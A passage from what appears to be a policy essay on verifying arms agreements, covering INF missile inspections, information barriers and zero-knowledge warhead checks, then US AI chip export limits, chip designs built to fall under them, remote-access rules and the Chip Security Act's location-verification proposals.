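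The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years, in May 2001, and this gap in coverage eventually mattered most. In its annual reports from 2014 to 2018, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new land-based cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said Russia had first tested it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty's limit.

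Continued inspections might not have settled the matter. The resident team at Votkinsk had watched a ballistic-missile plant, and the short-notice inspections had covered only sites on the treaty's list. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, after six months' notice, under an exit clause that each party could invoke at its own discretion.

The treaty also did not cover the warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each side could reuse them on weapons outside the treaty's limits.

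### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Most nuclear treaties have counted missiles, silos, submarines and bombers, which avoids the problem of identifying warheads. Counting these doesn't work for warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. If a state promised to dismantle a thousand warheads, inspectors would have to know that each sealed container held a real one. Otherwise the state could dismantle fakes and keep the real warheads.

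Inspectors could answer the question by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium emits, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The nuclear-weapon states want to keep these secrets from rivals, and they also have a duty under the NPT not to help anyone else build a bomb, so they can't simply show an IAEA inspector the data.

An *information barrier* is meant to solve this problem. It is a sealed instrument that takes the full measurement but reports only yes or no. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the version that came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a project by the United States, Russia and the IAEA that ran from 1996 to 2002. Opening this instrument disables it. The container goes into a large box, and lights show whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade (at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240),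 and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. If the minimum is 2 kg and the container holds 4 kg, the inspector sees a green light and learns only that the mass is above 2 kg.

A set of green lights doesn't prove that the container holds a warhead, because a plain lump of suitable plutonium would also pass. The parties to the Initiative accepted this limit at the outset, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project. Shea lists four levels of ambition, from monitoring only unclassified material to following a warhead from the moment it leaves its missile. The parties chose the second level, monitoring classified plutonium without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. They judged that anything higher would raise far greater security concerns.

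The parties were also slow to agree on who should supply the instrument. The host has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspector that its lights show the true result. If the IAEA built the instrument, American or Russian security officials would want to examine it by secret methods, and the IAEA would then have to check that they had not altered it. Mayhew adds that officials who rejected it might neither explain why nor return it. The parties decided to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they finished.

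Shea writes that Washington and Moscow were close to agreeing on a model legal agreement by November 2001. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen than its predecessor. An earlier US–Russian plutonium deal had already drawn attention away from the Initiative. In September 2002 the parties declared the work a success and ended it.

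Their final report said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems generous, since Mayhew lists equipment authentication, cost and the conditions for permanently removing material as unresolved, and Shea himself concedes that significant practical issues remained. American and Russian scientists carried on without the IAEA and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended.

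Britain and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the partners had to find out how much a state without weapons knowledge could verify without gaining any. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norwegian hosts played a nuclear-weapon state dismantling a mock weapon, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and British inspectors played a state without nuclear weapons. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier and kept it simple so that both could examine it.

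The United States and Sweden later joined them, and the four countries held a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. France and Germany ran another in 2019 and repeated it in 2022. These exercises tested procedures, such as escorting inspectors and tracking a container between rooms, but no government had to submit its own warheads for dismantlement under a treaty.

Inspectors have used radiation detectors under treaties, including in INF inspections documented by the Federation of American Scientists. They used them to tell missile types apart or, under the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia, to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was not emitting neutrons. Neither task required proving that a warhead was genuine.

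### The zero-knowledge protocol

An information barrier still contains the secret measurement, so the host must trust the seal and the inspector must trust the electronics. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

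*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, had illustrated the idea two years earlier with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the two buckets in each pair match, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly matched, but Bob can't work out how many marbles were in them because he never knew how many the buckets started with.

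For warheads, a beam of neutrons takes the place of the marbles. The beam passes through the object and strikes an array of detectors, and fewer neutrons arrive where the object is denser or thicker. Suppose that *c* neutrons normally reach a particular detector through a genuine warhead. The host secretly preloads that detector with *N* − *c* counts, where *N* is an agreed total. The beam then adds *c*:

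(*N* − *c*) + *c* = *N*

The host does this for every detector, each with its own *c*. If the object matches, every detector reads about *N*, as the inspector could have predicted. With *N* = 5,000, a value used in the simulations, random variation is about √5,000, or 71 counts. If the host has removed some plutonium, so that 300 extra neutrons reach one detector, that detector will read about 5,300, which is above the expected value by more than four times the usual variation.

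The host might instead preload an array to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random, after the host has prepared the arrays, which one goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. An array preloaded for the fake would produce an uneven picture if paired with the real warhead. A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) therefore claims 95 per cent confidence after the fifth round.

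The proof shows that the items match each other, but not that any of them is a warhead. A panel at Sandia examined the protocol in 2014, and Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the items could all match and still be empty containers. The inspector needs at least one reference warhead known to be real. Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking it from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes, but inspectors would then have to guard it continuously.

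The panel also worried that a clumsy test, like a dishonest one, could leak the host's secrets. If someone places a genuine warhead slightly off-centre, the counts no longer cancel, and the uneven picture could reveal part of its design. But the panel liked the inspector's late random choice, which could strengthen other methods too. It also noted that the inspector could safely examine a detector with a flat reading afterwards, which would make it easier to trust equipment in the other side's custody.

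The 2014 results came from simulations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later used neutrons to compare real objects without recording their structure, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The objects were arrangements of metal cubes rather than warheads.

### Why missiles and not warheads

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare because access that reveals compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities. Their explanation fits much of this history. Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches cheating. If τ is below some minimum, τ₁, the monitored state gains by cheating. Greater access raises τ, but it also reveals targets, weaknesses and unrelated secrets. Above some maximum, τ₂, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. Inspections can support an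 agreement only if τ₁ ≤ τ₂.

States can avoid the trade-off when they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice one being built. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few supplies it had. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors learned there.

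In negotiating the INF Treaty, the Reagan administration first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but it retreated when officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. The final treaty let each side see less. The Americans, for example, could learn the length of a missile stage without entering the plant that made it. Coe and Vaynman's account also helps explain the CargoScan dispute, which was about whether the machine would show more than that length.

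In their account, Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than protecting military strength. This complicates the theory, because the leaders' estimate of τ₂ changed without any change in the factories. Since a government's view of what it can safely reveal is partly political, it is hard to test the trade-off separately from the simpler explanation that the INF Treaty had political will behind it and the Trilateral Initiative lost it.

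Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must have the political will to consider a deal before anyone can usefully discuss enforcement. The timing of the Trilateral Initiative's end supports this, since it came soon after both countries changed presidents. But a lack of political will doesn't explain why New START left out warhead authentication. Both governments wanted that treaty, and they chose to count the warheads on deployed missiles, which let them reach an agreement without solving the harder problem of authenticating them.

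Missiles were also easier to inspect because they are large and come from few factories. Warheads are small, though an inspector can easily count sealed containers. It matters more whether the feature that separates a permitted object from a banned one is secret. At Votkinsk that feature was a difference of 20 centimetres, which the Soviet Union was willing to disclose. The features that best identify a warhead are part of its secret design. According to War on the Rocks, clusters of AI chips fall between missile silos and biological laboratories. They are large and use enough power to be found, but one cluster may serve commercial, intelligence and military users, and monitoring it could expose all of them.

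Immature equipment explains only part of the contrast. CargoScan was immature too, and inspections went ahead without it. Warhead inspectors have no such fallback, because they can't open the container and look. They depend completely on the instrument, so being unable to trust a device that the other side built or stored becomes a reason not to start. In Votkinsk the Americans ran their own machine, and the Soviets mainly had to check that it revealed no more than the two sides had agreed.

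Most plausibly, secrecy made the instrument necessary, distrust slowed its development, and the political opportunity passed before it was ready. This supports the pessimists on timing, but also MIRI's advice to do the technical work early. Two cases can't show that a finished instrument in 2001 would have saved the Trilateral Initiative, and the new governments' lack of interest suggests it might not have.

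The United States proposed the INF Treaty's verification regime in March 1987, the parties adopted it that December, and inspections began in July 1988. Inspectors at Votkinsk lacked X-ray capability until March 1990. The treaty still had its 13-year limit on inspections when it ended in 2019. The Trilateral Initiative ran from 1996 to 2002, but the parties did not adopt its method, and its prototype worked in 2009. The zero-knowledge method appeared as a concept in 2012 and in fuller form in 2014. As of December 2026, no treaty had adopted either method, and inspectors still had no agreed way to authenticate the first reference warhead.

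## US limits on AI chip exports: numerical rules and the products designed around them

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of computer chips above a set level of performance. China did not agree to the limits and got nothing in return, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the main control as "unilateral". The limits are therefore not a cooperation mechanism. But any agreement to register, cap or inspect AI chips would also need to define an AI chip in numbers, and manufacturers would then know what to design around.

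A treaty would probably also be slower to fix, because its parties would have to agree on every revision. The Bureau can rewrite its limits alone, and parts of the 2022 rule took effect the day it was released.

### Two limits, and a chip that met only one

The US government first acted in late August 2022, when it sent letters restricting exports by the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October, requiring a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

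One condition concerned processing performance:

bits per operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable, because many chips perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The rule used the highest result among the formats a chip supports. It excluded the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

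The other condition was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) between the chip and other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary memory. Training a large model takes many chips that must keep exchanging results, so a slow connection leaves them waiting for data.

The A100, then one of Nvidia's main AI chips, met both conditions. Nvidia lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a 600 GB/s link:

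312 × 16 = 4,992

The 8-bit figure, 624 trillion, gives the same result. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 312 trillion operations, so its processing score is also 4,992. But the A800's link runs at 400 GB/s. Even counting a second, slower connector like the A100's, which adds 64 GB/s, the A800 would reach only 464 GB/s. It did not meet the transfer condition, so it needed no licence under this rule.

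How much slower the A800 was than the A100 depended on how much of the work consisted of exchanging data. If an A100 spends 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 exchanging data, an A800 takes 30 milliseconds for the exchange, so the step takes 110 milliseconds instead of 100. If the exchange took up half of each step on the A100, the A800 would need 25 per cent longer. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by making the chip calculate and exchange data at the same time.

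Nvidia did the same with its next generation, selling China the H800, which kept the AI processing power of the H100 but had a slower link. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The rule had a gap in scope because it applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering whichever one mattered less to its customers. The Bureau acknowledged this gap a year later, when it said it needed to control chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI.

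### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau announced new limits on 17 October 2023, and they took effect a month later. The Bureau dropped the transfer condition (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It also renamed the processing score "total processing performance" (TPP) and clarified how to calculate it, because companies had complained that the old instructions allowed several answers. With only the processing condition left, the A800's score of 4,992 put it over the limit, and the H800 was far over it.

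If only one condition had been removed, a manufacturer could still have avoided the rule by selling several small chips that together matched a restricted one. The new limits therefore also use *performance density*, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced types of transistor. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a legal briefing, this was meant to stop buyers from combining small chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 800 mm² has a density of 6.25, and so does a chip with half the TPP (2,500) and half the area (400 mm²).

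The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets these limits for data-centre chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, with a 25-day review |
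| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to the Bureau, with a 25-day review |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from these limits if their TPP is below 4,800, so that the rule doesn't gradually come to cover gaming hardware.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. By the figures usually reported for it, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on a chip of about 814 mm²:

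TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 is below 4,800 in TPP and below 5.92 in density, so it needs no licence under the first two rows. The third row doesn't apply because the chip's TPP is 32 points too low, and the fourth doesn't apply because its density is under 3.2. At 150 trillion operations a second instead of 148, it would have required notice. Nvidia almost certainly kept it just under that limit on purpose.

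Even so, the H20 gave up much more performance than the A800. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, whereas the H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's. That made it a poor substitute for training large models, the use the Bureau most wanted to restrict. It was better suited to inference, because a model generating text has to read its weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processing power. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

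### Selling above the limit on purpose

From 2025, the more important changes came from political decisions about which chips could be sold. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. In July the administration said it would grant those licences, although the chip's specifications hadn't changed, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

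That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Under the revision, the bureau reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's TPP is about 16,000, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's.

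The new policy came with conditions:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s at home, it could send China up to 200,000.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch.
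- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places.

The laboratory test is a verification mechanism, but the case-by-case review lets the government make exceptions at its discretion. In 2026, the government decided to allow some sales above the 4,800 limit it had set; nobody had found a way around it.

Eastland reported in the Business Standard on 4 December that Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

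### Chinese buyers outside China

A government that limits chip exports by performance also has to decide who may use the chips and where. The 2022 rule applied to chips sent to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could still buy them.

In October 2023, 12 months after the first controls, the Bureau extended them to any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also began to require licences for many more destinations. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) puts the number at 43 countries and explains that the Bureau was targeting firms that forwarded chips to China. The headquarters test formally covered subsidiaries, but the Bureau addressed foreign subsidiaries again in guidance of May 2026, 31 months later, which suggests that the wording had not settled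 the matter.

The H200 policy covered only direct exports from the United States to China, and officials were still expected to refuse sales to Chinese companies in other countries. A company in Shanghai could therefore have a better chance of buying an H200 for use in China than for its subsidiary in Singapore.

A similar gap affected the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need licences. The list did not automatically cover firms owned by a listed company. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes a rule that took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. About six weeks later, after trade talks with China, the Bureau suspended the rule for a year. The rule was already in force, so slow procedure can't explain the delay.

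### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries instead of buying their own. A customer in China can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there, and download it, without anyone shipping a chip to China or selling one to a Chinese company.

The Bureau had long advised cloud providers that this was lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier view that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that demand for chips fell in China and rose in South-East Asia as the controls on buying tightened. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, probably to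 serve Chinese customers remotely and in some cases to smuggle chips onwards.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader fix, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but by then the new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Bureau instead warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies would be a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use. This warning was much narrower than a general ban on renting access to chips.

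The Bureau released a binding rule 18 months later, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China, or in any of 21 other embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or several that share work, and it also covers chips installed earlier. An operator that changes its customers may therefore need permission for equipment it already owns.

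The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the usual training speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. The limit allows substantial training runs but not the largest ones. It is less suited to restricting inference, because a customer can split inference across unconnected data centres more easily than a single training run.

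The drafters anticipated some obvious evasions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when someone else trains a model and supplies it to a restricted company. Operators already serving such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, but companies headquartered in the US can avoid this by reporting monthly.

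Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. Operators have to report that they are using the exemption, but it may be hard to police because the same chips can also train other models. To confirm a report, officials would need to know what the chips had computed.

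It is also unclear whether the rule will survive in court. The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company is "for" that company. If so, the ban existed but nobody enforced it. This is hard to believe, because the Bureau had told providers that the service was unregulated. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

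Congress may settle the question with the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House helped write the act's own provisions against remote access by Chinese companies. The act would also bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not yet passed this one.

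### How long each repair took

| Rule | What followed | Next repair | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: processing and transfer limits | A800 and H800, with slower links | October 2023: transfer condition dropped | 12 |
| October 2022: licences for exports to China | Purchases by subsidiaries elsewhere | October 2023: headquarters test, with guidance in May 2026 | 12, then 31 |
| October 2023: TPP and density limits | H20, just below the limits | April 2025: licence requirement, eased in July | 18 |
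| October 2023: headquarters test | Chips rented in overseas data centres | November 2026: remote-access rule | 37 |

The table leaves out revisions that did not respond to a particular product or practice. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the Bureau's reach over chips and equipment made abroad. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips.

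Some of the early problems with the 2022 chip controls came from haste. The Bureau received 43 relevant comments on the controls, covering 78 topics. One commenter said that officials had not seemed ready to explain the rule. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That is a reasonable defence, but longer consultation with chip engineers might well have caught the loophole that Nvidia exploited within weeks with the A800.

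### Did the limits fail?

Critics can argue that the first limits did little to restrict Nvidia's Chinese customers. For a year Chinese companies could buy chips with the A100's full processing power, and DeepSeek trained a strong model on the H800 despite its slower links. Chinese companies then rented chips they couldn't buy. If the Institute for Progress is right, renting provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. Smuggling adds more, but no change to the performance limits would have stopped smugglers, who were already breaking the law.

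Defenders of the rules can reply that the revisions worked. No later product got around the rule the way the A800 had, and Nvidia had to give up about 85 per cent of the H100's processing power to stay below the 2023 limits. Renting also leaves Chinese companies dependent on foreign operators, whom Washington can threaten with the loss of future chips, as it did in November 2026. Nvidia's behaviour suggests that restrictions matter commercially. Senator Jim Banks said the company spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his that would have given American customers first call on its chips. The Korea Times cites a report that Nvidia was also among the strongest opponents of curbs on remote access.

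The overall effect of the limits is hard to measure because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. Since 2025, US government licences have made it harder still, because an H200 that reached China with permission does not show whether the limits could be evaded.

The defenders have the better case on chip specifications, while the critics are more convincing about who uses the chips. The Bureau took a year to fix a badly chosen measure, which is fast for a regulator but about half a typical chip generation. It took three years to restrict renting, although the practice was widely known. The main obstacles were the Bureau's doubts about its authority, divisions within the government and lobbying by the most affected company, rather than the difficulty of drafting a definition. WilmerHale sees signs of those divisions in the Bureau's unusual statement that the Treasury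 and the National Security Council had directed the rule.

An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by letting a technical body update the definition of a controlled chip without renegotiating the whole text. It would also have to cover rented chips from the start, since a register of owners would not show who was using the chips.

The government sent its first notices in August 2022 and issued the general rule on 7 October, and the chip limits took effect on 21 October. Within weeks, the A800 exposed a gap in the limits. The Bureau adopted a fix 12 months after the general rule, and it took effect a month later. The headquarters test of October 2023 covered foreign subsidiaries, and further guidance followed in May 2026. Remote access remained largely open until 19 November 2026, 49 months after the first rule and 37 months after the headquarters test. Existing providers had a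 further 90 days to obtain licences. As of 4 December, the AI Overwatch Act had not received a final vote.

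## The Chip Security Act: from a tracking requirement to a choice of methods

Export controls specify where AI chips may go, but American officials have no routine way to find out where a chip is once a customer has it. In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to give them one. Its first version required exported AI chips to have *location verification*, a check on where a chip is. By December 2026, when congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, it instead allowed a choice of methods, some of which rely on visits by auditors or statements from the owner.

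### Measuring distance by delay

The best-known method is older than the bill. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed it in 2024. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank.) A server at a known place, or landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its private key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms) and has to go there and back, so:

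greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 ms places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark that receives it. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the calculated distance of each one.

Whether an accuracy of 1,000 km is enough depends on geography. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so a reply to a Singapore landmark within 15 ms rules out Hainan and the mainland. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so the same reply time there would prove little. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.5 ms to rule out China.

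Real replies take longer than the physical minimum because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. A chip 400 km away could in theory answer in 4 ms, but if its reply takes 10 ms, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km, which is a correct but less useful bound.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured how much this matters on rented chips. They identified each chip by timing patterns in its memory rather than by a built-in key, but calculated distances in the same way. For a chip supposedly in Sofia, the best of 30 landmarks gave a circle with a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. For another chip, they used 168 landmarks, and the nearest got a reply in 0.79 ms. This gave a circle with a radius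 of 79 km, which ruled out all eleven false locations.

A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence of its location. An owner can also delay replies on purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would make the area where the chip could be suspiciously large, which could prompt an investigation. That depends on someone treating slow and missing replies as warnings rather than network faults, and then investigating them.

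The guarantee holds only if the key is secret, nobody has taken over the landmarks, and officials calculate distance using a speed no connection can exceed. If they use ordinary internet speeds, a chip on an unusually fast private line will look closer than it is.

Even a perfect test can't locate a chip in a warehouse or a shipping container, because the chip has to be running and online to respond. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass without any cheating.

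### A demonstration on existing chips

Engineers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used rented Google servers as landmarks, which suggests that a national scheme might not need to build its own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the prototype as rudimentary. The demonstration showed that chips already on the market could respond to the landmarks with only new software. It did not show whether the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it, or across hundreds of thousands of chips.

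Verifying chips' location this way would be cheap. IAPS estimates that the new firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year, for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

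Estimates of the time needed vary more. One IAPS estimate is as short as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years.

### What is known about smuggling

When the bill appeared, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, was about to publish an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. AI Frontiers adds that the figure could be from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. The later estimate of 450,000 over 2024 and 2025 falls within that range. Erich Grunewald of IAPS thought that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's AI training capacity.

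Individual smuggling cases are better documented than the total amount of smuggling. In one case, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears.

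In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the group had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came, so it set out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If the allegations are true, an ordinary site visit missed a diversion that a timing test would probably have flagged, because a replica has no key and can't sign a reply.

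Nvidia denied the problem for much of this period. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he made a similar claim that November, five months after Nvidia's top lawyer had put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the Justice Department is investigating.

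On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the chips change hands several times after Nvidia sells them.

### Two versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues introduced a companion bill in the House a week later. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

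| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year, for the final rule |
| Purpose of the check | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods | Any technique that verifies location | Site audits, owners' confirmations, timing, or another method that gives significant confidence |
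| Reports of diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | At the Commerce Department's discretion |
| New hardware | Possible | No duty to require it |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Department must study it | No duty to require it |
| Chips | All in the listed export categories | Only those for data centres |
| Waiver | None | Yes, under conditions |

Cotton's 180-day deadline left the Commerce Department little time to consult anyone, and haste had already left a loophole in its 2022 chip limits. Huizenga's bill calls for a report to Congress within 210 days, a draft rule within 270 and a final rule within 365, with public comment during the process. This fixes a real defect but adds six months. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the new deadlines are far too long for the pace of AI. She also notes that they are maximums, so the department could move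 faster. Neither bill specifies what happens if the department misses a deadline.

Allowing audits closes a gap in the original bill, because audits can find chips that are switched off or still in their boxes, which timing can't. But the amendment also creates a loophole by asking only for "periodic" audits. Rehman points out that an owner with advance notice can rearrange the evidence. The department could insist on surprise visits, but the text doesn't require them. After the Super Micro indictment, it would also be sensible to require auditors to switch machines on and have the chips sign a reply.

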